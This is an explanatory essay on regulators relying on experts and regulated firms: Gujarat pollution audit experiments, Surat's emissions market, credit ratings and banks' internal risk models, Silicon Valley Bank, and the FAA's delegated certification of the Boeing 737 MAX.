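Milgrom and Roberts show that this depends on whether, each time the agency is about to make a wrong decision, some informed party prefers the right one and has the evidence to bring it about. Two firms that sell the same pesticide would both withhold the three failures. In regulation, the opposing side is often missing or lacks evidence, because the people a product might harm are scattered and the test results belong to its maker. The result also doesn't apply to opinions that nobody can verify, or to facts that none of the parties knows. Proposals to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other are subject to the same conditions.

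In *Expert Failure* (2018), the economist Roger Koppl makes a broader case for rivalry. He defines an expert as anyone paid for an opinion and assumes that experts respond to their surroundings as other people do. Their reliability then depends mainly on the structure of the market for opinions. A professional licence or a protected government post can give an expert a monopoly, so that clients hear only one view. Koppl wants rival experts to be free to disagree and newcomers to be free to enter the market. Forensic science is a leading example. If one police laboratory examines all the evidence in a city, nobody may notice its errors, whether they come from fraud or from an honest analyst influenced by knowing which suspect the detectives favoured. A second laboratory that re-examined some samples without knowing the first result would catch both kinds of error. A review, *Expert Failure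 and The Intellectual Crisis of American Public Administration*, stresses that Koppl does not dismiss incentives but shifts the emphasis to how institutions produce and use knowledge.

Some of the evidence above supports him. The theorem about comparing two forecasters shows that rivalry can reveal what examining one expert alone cannot. The Good Judgment Project admitted thousands of people without credentials and found some of its best forecasters among them. But rivalry works this way only if the rivals behave independently, and they may not. *Independent versus Collective Expertise* (Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov, 2023) models several experts who worry about their reputations and therefore have a reason to herd. An expert whose evidence goes against the accepted view may keep quiet because she suspects that clients will think her incompetent. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*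 (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) studies two experts who compete for standing. Both can report everything they know if they start with equal reputations, but one who starts ahead may do better by making the two of them harder to compare. Open entry also lets in charlatans, and where clients never observe the outcomes that would expose them, a client may choose the expert who tells him what he wants to hear.

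The philosopher Scott Scheall argues that discussions of policymakers' motives should start with what policymakers don't know. *Ignorance and the Incentive Structure confronting Policymakers* defines an epistemic burden as everything a person would still need to learn to bring about a goal deliberately. Policymakers have every incentive to achieve world peace, but that incentive doesn't give them the knowledge to do it. Scheall argues that ignorance also shapes incentives, because people disregard what they think they cannot do. Officials therefore tend to choose goals they know how to reach, and may only pretend to pursue the others. On this view, some of what looks like selfishness or capture begins as ignorance. An official who cannot work out how to make banks safe may settle for something easier, such as a visible campaign about bank safety.

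A reviewer of Scheall's paper objected that politicians seem eager to take on enormous tasks such as rebuilding a health system, presumably because they don't realise how little they know. Scheall replied that those efforts were largely public relations, and that the resulting laws were much less ambitious than voters had wanted. But if modest policies show that officials avoid what they don't understand, and ambitious ones count as pretence, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the theory. Scheall offers conceptual analysis and does not test the claim.

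Scheall's statement that incentives cannot lighten an epistemic burden is true at any given moment but less so over time. He distinguishes the burden from the cost of overcoming it, and money can cover that cost. The forecaster who would earn $62 a question by studying will know more next month than she does today. No bonus would similarly improve a forecast for 2100, because she would not know what to study and would never find out whether it had helped. An agency considering paying for accuracy would therefore do well to ask whether anyone has the knowledge or could get it before deciding how large the reward should be.

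## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Whether a factory breaks the pollution laws is hidden, but anyone with sampling equipment and access to the chimney can find out. Between 2009 and 2021, a group of economists ran a series of randomised experiments on this problem with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the Indian state's environmental regulator.

### The old audit system

The board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court concluded that the board's inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits and required plants with high pollution potential to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the board. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as bond issuers do with credit rating agencies.

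The rules for auditors were strict, but almost nobody checked their work. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples. The board considered the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits because the board ignored them, but the court refused.

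### Changing who pays the auditor

The economists took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit, and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and independently measured the same pollutants at the same spot.

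In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The payer needs the back-check to judge accuracy, just as someone paying a forecaster needs to know the outcome, but the back-check is available within weeks.

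Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. For suspended particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas, auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range in which the back-checks found 19 per cent. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors were writing down a passing number to avoid the cost of measuring. Across all the air and water pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

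Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have reduced their pollution that day, so part of the gap between the audit readings and the back-checks may reflect a real difference in pollution. But plants in the new system had the same notice, and their gap was much smaller. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent under that system, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

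Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations where the new rules applied, so they already knew how to do an honest audit, and the improvement did not come from recruiting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That would be about 43 milligrams per litre for one common measure of organic waste in water, which had a legal limit of 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is also larger because of a few very dirty plants under the old system. It drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings, though they think those readings are genuine because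 the plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which could reduce their pollution a great deal and still break the law. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the electricity made up over 70 per cent of the board's responses when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but under 10 per cent when the plant was below one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, however accurate its audit.

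### Which part did the work

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. Nobody can tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central fee, the back-checks or the accuracy pay.

The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business, even with back-checks. If randomly assigned auditors received only the old fee, they would lose money on an honest audit. Without back-checks, auditors could skip the sampling and keep the extra money from the higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so the higher fee alone gave a typical auditor no reason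 to start measuring.

Some direct evidence on accuracy pay comes from the start of the second year, when it was introduced. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling from season to season, but it then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. Reports under the old system showed no such jump. This comparison is weaker than the main experiment because all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time. The number of audit firms taking part also rose from 18 to 27 that year, so the jump may partly reflect a different mix of firms. The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. Auditors under the old system reported more accurately after one of their plants had received a surprise back-check, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

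Gujarat was a favourable place to try the reform. A laboratory can measure particulates and organic waste, the law already set a limit for each, and a second measurement was cheap. The board also had the power to punish and sometimes used it. The researchers tentatively estimated that the whole reform, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment, cost $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of $7,300 a plant.

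If an auditor must judge whether a complicated design is safe, a back-checker cannot test that judgment by repeating a measurement, and paying auditors to match a second opinion would reward agreement, as reciprocal scoring does. Proposals to pay the auditors of AI companies from a common pool face the same problem. Even in Gujarat, back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran for longer than two years. They had less reason to collude during the experiment because the colleges they came from never audited this class of plant.

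In January 2015 the board issued new guidelines that adopted random assignment of auditors, fees that plants cannot negotiate, and random checks by independent technical staff, according to IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*.

### More inspections, little effect

The board also sends its own inspectors. Alongside the audit reform, the same economists tested whether sending them more often would improve compliance. The experiment covered 960 plants, and the treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of social policies. The researchers spread the extra visits randomly across the treatment plants, so the board could not choose where they went.

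Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that compliance rose only slightly. They attribute this to the board already using its inspectors selectively. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The board saved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, which random visits were less likely to reach. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group.

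The researchers then built a model of how the board chooses its targets. In their simulations, inspections the board directs itself reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not test this directly, because the board never received extra inspections to use as it liked.

Random assignment helped with auditors because it stopped plants from picking a lenient one, but assigning inspectors at random meant ignoring what the board's staff had learned about which plants were worst. This was the kind of local knowledge Hayek described, although here officials held some of it. The researchers found that the board had poor information about pollution even when staff used this knowledge to target inspections, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

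### A market for emissions in Surat

With an accurate reading, the board knows how much a plant emits, but not how much it would cost the plant to emit less. Under the ordinary rules, every plant faces the same limit on the concentration of particulates in its chimney gas, whatever its age, size or fuel. In 2019 the board instead tried a market in particulate emissions in Surat, a city of 7 million people with a large textile industry. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the world's first such market.

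All 318 plants in the experiment, most of them burning coal or lignite, had to install monitors that continuously measure the weight of particulates leaving the chimney. The researchers randomly placed 162 plants in the market and left 156 under the ordinary rules. For the market plants, the board capped total emissions and issued permits, each allowing a plant to emit one kilogram within a period of four to six weeks. It gave away 80 per cent of the permits in proportion to the size of each plant's boilers and other heaters, and offered the rest at auction. Plants could then trade permits, mainly at weekly auctions. A plant that ended a period without enough permits paid 200 rupees for each missing kilogram, out of a deposit it had made in advance. Permits usually sold for between 5 and 16 rupees each.

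Greenstone and colleagues illustrate the gain from trading permits with two real plants, given the pseudonyms Surat Polyfilm and Mahadev Textiles. Suppose a rule allows each plant to emit 1,090 kilograms. Cutting one more kilogram would cost Polyfilm about 6 rupees, while emitting one more would save Mahadev about 14 rupees. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, Polyfilm gains most by cutting its emissions to 366 kilograms and selling 724 permits. Mahadev buys them and emits 1,814 kilograms. Total emissions stay the same, but Polyfilm is 2,533 rupees better off and Mahadev 1,279, after paying for the cuts and the permits.

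To order this division directly, the board would have to know how each plant's costs change with every kilogram it cuts. The researchers estimated that in one trading period, at equal emissions, a further cut would cost a plant at the 75th percentile of the cost ranking about twice as much as a plant at the 25th. With permits, each manager needs to know only the plant's own costs and the permit price. This is Hayek's argument about tin, except that the board has to create the scarcity by setting a cap.

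Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than plants under the ordinary rules, depending on how the researchers fill in missing readings. Market plants held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 per cent of the time, or 97 per cent without a concession to plants still closed after the pandemic lockdown. Before the market opened, only 66 per cent of the same plants met the concentration limit. The researchers also estimate that trading cut the cost of achieving a given level of emissions by 11 per cent.

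Like the audit experiment, this one compared two whole systems. Plants in the market could trade, but they also faced a tighter cap, automatic fines, and a limit on the total weight of their emissions instead of the concentration. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the fall in emissions to the strictness of the cap and better compliance. Trading mainly affected how much the reductions cost.

In an earlier randomised trial, installing the monitors did not by itself reduce plants' pollution. Under the ordinary rules, the board could use a monitor's readings to decide where to send an inspector, but only a sample taken in person could justify a penalty. Plants in the market also had a reason to let the monitor fail. Think Global Health reports that readings were regularly missing and that factories blamed their internet connections. Like the sceptical agency in the pesticide example, the board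 responded by entering a high figure whenever a reading was missing. "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working," the economist Michael Greenstone recalled.

The board also enforced the fines from the start. Two plants held too few permits in the first period. One paid its fine, but the other had not lodged its deposit, so the board closed it for two weeks and collected 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

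The estimate of an 11 per cent saving is less direct than the result on emissions. The researchers inferred each plant's costs from 8,433 bids, assuming that a plant bids what it would cost to cut one more kilogram of emissions. They then compared the market's division of emissions among plants with the divisions they would expect under the ordinary rules. The saving covers only the running costs of reducing pollution. Monitoring costs about $5,000 a plant each year, while a plant would save only about $650 in running costs if the market cut emissions by 30 per cent. The economic case for the market therefore depends on the health benefits. The researchers value the longer lives from a 30 per cent cut across Surat's industry at no less than 25 times the cost.

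The board also learned from the market. It first set the cap at 280 tonnes a month, assuming that every plant would run at full capacity and emit at the legal limit. Monitoring showed that this cap was too generous, and permits sold cheaply, so the board lowered it in steps to 170 tonnes. The board still had to use its own judgment to choose the cap, because it could learn from plants' bids what cleaner air costs them but not what it is worth to the people who breathe it.

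The board brought Surat's remaining experimental plants into the market in 2022 and opened a second market in Ahmedabad in 2023. The Wire's *Pollution Markets May Hold Promise But Regulatory Mechanisms Remain Crucial in India* argues that such markets cannot yet replace ordinary limits and penalties. The Surat market relied on earlier rules that had made plants install filters and other cleaning equipment, though the board had been unable to make them use it properly. Greenstone and colleagues think this is partly why the reductions were so cheap.

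## Credit ratings and banks' own risk models

Bank supervisors are trying to prevent losses that may never happen, so they have no instrument like the monitor the Gujarat board could put in a chimney to weigh what came out. They need to know how likely borrowers are to stop paying, and they have mostly relied on other people's estimates. At first these came from credit rating agencies, and since 2007 many have come from the banks themselves.

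### Capital and risk weights

Supervisors use the estimates to decide how much capital a bank must have. Capital is money that shareholders have put into the bank or left in it, rather than money the bank has borrowed. If a bank has lent €100 and €8 of that is capital, it can lose €8 before its depositors are at risk. Left alone, banks tend to choose less capital than is good for the public. Governments insure deposits and often rescue large banks, so the people who lend to a bank have little reason to check how safe it is.

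In 1988 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, set minimum capital at 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted for risk. Banks multiplied the value of each asset by a weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent. A €10 million loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent and required €800,000 of capital, while an asset of the same size with a weight of 20 per cent required €160,000.

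This agreement, now called Basel I, treated all companies alike. A bank needed as much capital to lend to a solid manufacturer as to a struggling one. Because the struggling one paid more interest, the rule gave banks a reason to prefer lending to it. To draw finer distinctions, supervisors would have had to judge thousands of borrowers one by one. And some of what matters about a borrower, such as whether its managers are any good, is local knowledge that rarely gets beyond the loan officer.

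### Ratings that the seller pays for

Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's already graded bonds from triple-A downwards, and US lawmakers and regulators began using these grades to decide what banks and other institutions could safely buy. They wanted an independent third party with market expertise to identify safe investments, according to a US Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Basel II, which began to replace Basel I in 2007, also let regulators base banks' capital requirements on ratings. Under its standard approach, a loan to a triple-A company had a risk weight of 20 per cent and a loan to an unrated one 100 per cent.

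Regulators' reliance on ratings helped change who paid for them. Investors originally bought the agencies' reports, but according to Demos, a US think tank, photocopiers let them read the reports without paying. By then regulators had made ratings essential to anyone selling a security, so from about 1970 the agencies began charging the sellers instead. The sellers wanted high grades because regulated institutions could buy only highly rated securities.

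A seller could also approach several agencies and use the most favourable opinion, a practice known as ratings shopping. Even if three agencies make only honest errors, some too high and some too low, the published grade will be too high on average if the seller always picks the highest. Agencies that want the business then have a reason to be lenient. Gujarat removed the same temptation by no longer letting plants choose or pay their auditors, but no regulator did this for mortgage securities.

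To make these securities, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold the income in slices, or tranches. Losses fell first on the lowest tranche, so the top one could earn a triple-A rating even if many of the loans were poor. Banks then bought the lower tranches, which were hard to sell, and repackaged them as collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), most of which also received triple-A ratings.

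These ratings depended heavily on how likely the agency thought a CDO's holdings were to fail together. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a CDO contains ten lower tranches, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing, and its top part loses money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000. If the tranches would all fail together, in a nationwide fall in house prices, the chance is 1 in 20. Regulators who relied on the rating were also relying on the agency's view of how far house prices in different places would fall together, and there was little recent experience to test that view against.

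The business was very profitable. Senator Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, said in a statement released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the three largest agencies' annual revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. Most of the increase came from rating complex products.

*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities from 2006 to 2007. The downgrades began in July 2007, and on one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or put on watch over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The two agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their triple-A ratings on such products to junk. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, called the three largest agencies "key enablers of the financial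 meltdown", because banks could not have sold the securities without their approval.

It is harder to establish how much of this was honest error. Nicolas Weill, who had led the Moody's team monitoring mortgage securities, told the commission that in early 2007 the company believed the securities it rated had sufficient protection against losses (Weill, 2010, *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*). The Senate subcommittee found that analysts at both agencies had known for years that lending standards were slipping. It also found that accurate ratings would have cost the agencies business. There is some evidence that sellers shopped for favourable ratings. By January 2008, CDO tranches rated by only one agency had been downgraded more often and more severely than tranches rated by several, as one would expect if sellers had discarded the less favourable opinions.

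### How a lower estimate saves capital

Most borrowers have no credit rating. In Germany, whose companies issue few bonds, only about 0.1 per cent of the firms in a large sample of bank loans had one. For unrated borrowers, supervisors could set a flat risk weight or rely on the bank, which had the borrower's accounts and knew its managers. Basel II allowed large banks to base the weight on their own estimate of the chance that the borrower would default within a year.

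Suppose a bank lends €10 million without collateral to a large company and estimates its chance of default within a year at 0.38 per cent, the median in the German data. The calculation begins with the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. Basel II assumes that companies tend to fail together in recessions, which makes this share about 8.3 per cent. The simpler version of the approach assumes that the bank loses 45 per cent of each loan that defaults, or about 3.7 per cent of all the money lent. The formula then subtracts the average yearly loss, which interest income should cover, and adds an allowance for the length of the loan and a small general margin. The resulting capital requirement is 5.19 per cent of the loan, or €519,000.

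If the bank had put the chance of default at 0.49 per cent, it would have needed €585,000 of capital. Lowering the estimate by about a fifth therefore saves €66,000 of capital on this one loan. A reduction of a given size saves the most capital on loans that already look very safe.

Unlike a proper scoring rule, Basel II rewarded banks immediately for a low forecast of default risk, whatever happened to the borrower later. To prevent abuse, supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to show that they had used it internally for at least three years. Banks also had to check each model against actual defaults every year and adjust it if it was wrong. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters in total.

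### What happened in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested the banks' estimates using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, 45 adopted the model-based approach, and they accounted for about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time over up to five years, so in the meantime each bank had some loans under the new approach and others still under fixed weights. These banks reported a chance of default for every loan, but a lower figure reduced the capital they had to hold only for loans already under the new approach.

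The table compares the two sets of loans from 2008 to 2012, all made by the same 45 banks.

| | Capital based on the bank's estimate | Capital based on fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.76% | 2.62% |
| Share that actually defaulted within a year | 2.59% | 2.17% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

When their default estimates affected capital, the banks predicted too few defaults in every year of the study, including the recovery after the financial crisis. Their other estimates were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

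The two sets contained different borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at firms that borrowed from at least two of these banks. A firm that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all its loans, so the banks were forecasting the same event. Estimates for the same firm in the same year were still 22 to 29 per cent lower when they determined a bank's capital requirement.

Banks underestimated default risk most on the loans where doing so most reduced the capital they needed. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted an average default rate of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. The banks needed €1.90 of capital for every €100 of these loans, but would have needed €6.10 if they had used the actual default rate. In the quarter with the highest estimates, using the actual rate would have raised the requirement only from €13.50 to €14.30. Banks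 that were short of capital gave lower estimates than well-capitalised banks for the same firm. Using actual default rates for all the loans would have raised the required capital by about €35 billion, or 76 per cent.

The approved models distinguished riskier firms from safer ones slightly better than the models still awaiting approval, so the banks' knowledge of their borrowers was useful. But the approved models set the general level of risk too low.

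### Whether the banks knew

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were riskier than they reported. They charged more on the loans for which they reported less risk, even when the researchers compared loans to the same firm in the same year. If loan officers had believed the low estimates, competition would probably have pushed the rates down.

Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from firms' accounts and repayment patterns, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. They also consider explanations that involve no deliberate misreporting. One is that the bank whose model is most optimistic about a firm may offer it the best terms and win its business, so that the register comes to contain mostly estimates of risk that are too low. But these banks charged higher rates, when honest optimism would presumably have led them to charge less.

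Rigid rules could also explain this. Banks could not change an approved model without permission, but they could change interest rates at any time, so the rates might reflect news that was not yet in the model. The researchers doubt this explanation because the mismatch between capital and losses looked worse under the advanced version of Basel II, which gives banks more freedom, but this comparison was too imprecise to settle the matter. The interest rates show that people in the bank had information about risk that its capital calculation left out. This does not establish that anyone set out to deceive, and the researchers do not accuse the banks of fraud.

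The bias was concentrated in new lending. Estimates for existing loans did not fall when their portfolios moved to the new approach. Supervisors would easily have noticed such a fall. But in 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers may have stopped recording bad impressions of a borrower once doing so meant the bank had to hold more capital. Models that passed inspection on old loans could then produce estimates that were too low for new ones.

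Supervisors had little chance of catching this. They examined hundreds of models separately, and the loans covered by any one model produce few defaults to learn from. If a model covers 200 firms and puts each firm's chance of default at 0.06 per cent a year when the true chance is 0.53 per cent, no firm will default in about one year in three. The interest rates in the banks' loan contracts might have exposed the problem, but supervisors did not see them because nobody had asked for them.

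### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a US bank, failed in March 2023 although its supervisors had found some of its weaknesses. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds backed by the US government or its agencies. Nobody doubted that these bonds would pay, but their prices fell as interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year, the bank's published accounts showed unrealized losses nearly as large as its capital. Depositors had good reason to withdraw their money quickly, and did so, because most of the bank's deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full.

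The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did identify. The first failure was partly one of knowledge, although nobody had hidden the facts. Another inspection or a better model would have done little to correct the second, because supervisors already knew about those problems.

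KQED reported that the review partly blamed 2019 rule changes that exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and a shift towards less assertive supervision. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* disputes this and points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rapid interest rate increases. Those increases explain the losses on the bonds, but not why supervisors who had found weaknesses failed to get them corrected.

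More data would have helped German supervisors, who lacked the interest rates. In the American case, an automatic rule might have worked better, like the automatic fines in Surat. US regulators proposed one in March 2026. Large regional banks would have to subtract from their capital most paper losses on securities they might sell. Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief* reports that the change would be phased in over five years. A fall in bond prices would then reduce a bank's capital ratio even if its supervisors hesitated. Stricter requirements might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, however. The Federal Reserve's review, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), concluded only that they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

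### Crude limits as a backstop

Since the financial crisis, regulators have added limits that depend less on anyone's estimate of risk. The simplest is the leverage ratio, which requires a minimum amount of capital for every €100 of assets, whatever they are, so a bank cannot lower the requirement by changing an estimate. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a later review of the evidence, favours simple rules of this kind, combined with high capital requirements.

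Defenders of internal models reply that banks can exploit crude rules too, as they did under Basel I. Suppose the only rule is a leverage ratio set at the international minimum, €3 of capital for every €100 of assets. A bank can then sell its government bonds and lend the money to companies, earning more interest without needing more capital. A leverage ratio therefore encourages risk when it is the tightest constraint. If it is looser than the risk-based rule for most banks, it mainly constrains banks that claim nearly all their assets are safe.

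US regulators gave much the same reason when they relaxed their leverage rule for the largest banks in November 2025. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wanted the rule to serve as a backstop and not to discourage low-risk business such as holding government bonds, according to Mondaq's *Vice Chair Bowman Talks Tailoring*. Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026) reports that the change lowers the capital required of the parent companies by less than 2 per cent but gives some of their deposit-taking subsidiaries more relief.

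Another limit, the output floor, lets banks keep using their own models but restricts how far the models can reduce required capital. The Basel Committee agreed in 2017 that a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its own models must be at least 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard approach. The €10 million loan in the earlier example had a modelled weight of about 65 per cent, compared with a standard weight of 100 per cent. For a bank made up entirely of such loans, the floor would raise the capital required for each from €519,000 to €580,000, almost as much as the higher estimate would have required.

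The European Union began to apply its floor in January 2025, at 50 per cent. The level for 2026 is 55 per cent, too low to affect the bank in the example, and it is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, as amended in 2024, makes a concession for companies without a rating. Until the end of 2032, banks may calculate the floor using a standard weight of 65 per cent for these companies, provided that the bank itself puts the chance of default at no more than 0.5 per cent. The floor is meant to check the bank's estimates, but for these loans it depends partly on one of them. In January 2025, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the UK version of the rules to January 2027, so the UK floor had not yet started in late 2026.

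The United States plans to go further and drop the internal-model approach. Its largest banks currently calculate their capital requirements with both their own models and a standard method, and must meet the stricter result. Under the March 2026 proposals, they would use a single standardised method, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. The whole package would cut required capital by an estimated 4.8 per cent at the largest banks and 5.2 per cent at large regional ones. A 2023 version would have raised it by 16 per cent for the banks affected. On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve expected to finish the rules shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

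Stress tests are a less crude check, because the supervisor builds its own models. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the results to set part of their capital requirement. For 2026 it tested 32 banks against a scenario in which unemployment reaches 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent (Federal Reserve 2026). Supervisors therefore have their own estimate of the risks in banks' assets, but they still depend on the banks for data about those assets.

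A supervisor's model can also be wrong, and banks complain that they cannot challenge one they have not seen. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to invite public comment every year on its stress test scenarios and on important changes to the models (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. The board expects these changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their total much. Michael Barr, who had led the Silicon Valley Bank review, voted against the changes and warned that they would significantly weaken the test (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*).

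Outside comment may well uncover mistakes in the Federal Reserve's models. But a bank that knows exactly how a model works can look for assets that the model treats as safer than they are, just as an ignorant forecaster can prepare for a test he knows in advance. The board kept some protection against this by adding a second market shock to the test for banks with large trading businesses. It will count whichever shock causes a bank the larger loss.

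## Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Bank supervisors let banks build their own risk models but still approve the models themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether airliners are safe enough to carry passengers, delegates much of the approval to the manufacturer's employees, who check their own company's designs on the agency's behalf.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX this way in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. Boeing had made this software more powerful a year before certification, and few of the people responsible for checking the aircraft knew.

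### How the FAA delegates

Before a new model can carry passengers, the FAA must certify that its design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer plans how to prove that each part of the design complies, then runs the tests and analyses. For each rule, somebody must judge whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA calls this judgment a finding of compliance, and US law lets the agency delegate it to qualified people outside government. Boeing pays a unit of about 1,500 people to do this work, but they must act for the FAA when they make a finding.

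FAA engineers make the findings that the agency has not delegated to Boeing, and they audit the Boeing unit that makes the rest. FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a separate FAA board assesses how much training pilots need before switching from an earlier model.

After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from NASA, its own staff and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) records that the FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans and delegated more as the project went on. The agency initially kept the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too.

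One argument for delegation is that the FAA has too few staff to do all the work itself. The office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to cover five families of jet. To make every finding itself, the agency would need hundreds more engineers, and most people who understand the latest flight controls work for manufacturers. Most aviation authorities delegate for the same reason. The Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that even extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe, provided the regulator stays closely involved.

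The safety record also counts in favour of delegation. Over the five years before the review, there was about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance contributed to this record, so it does not prove that delegation works well, but it does make it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general.

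In the worked example of the pollutant limit, an agency gained by delegating the decision to an expert who knew much more and wanted almost the same thing. Aircraft manufacturers have more reason to be careful than a polluting factory does, because a crash can ruin them. But delay costs them money this year, while a rare fault may not cause an accident for a long time.

### How MCAS became more powerful

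The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. The software relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

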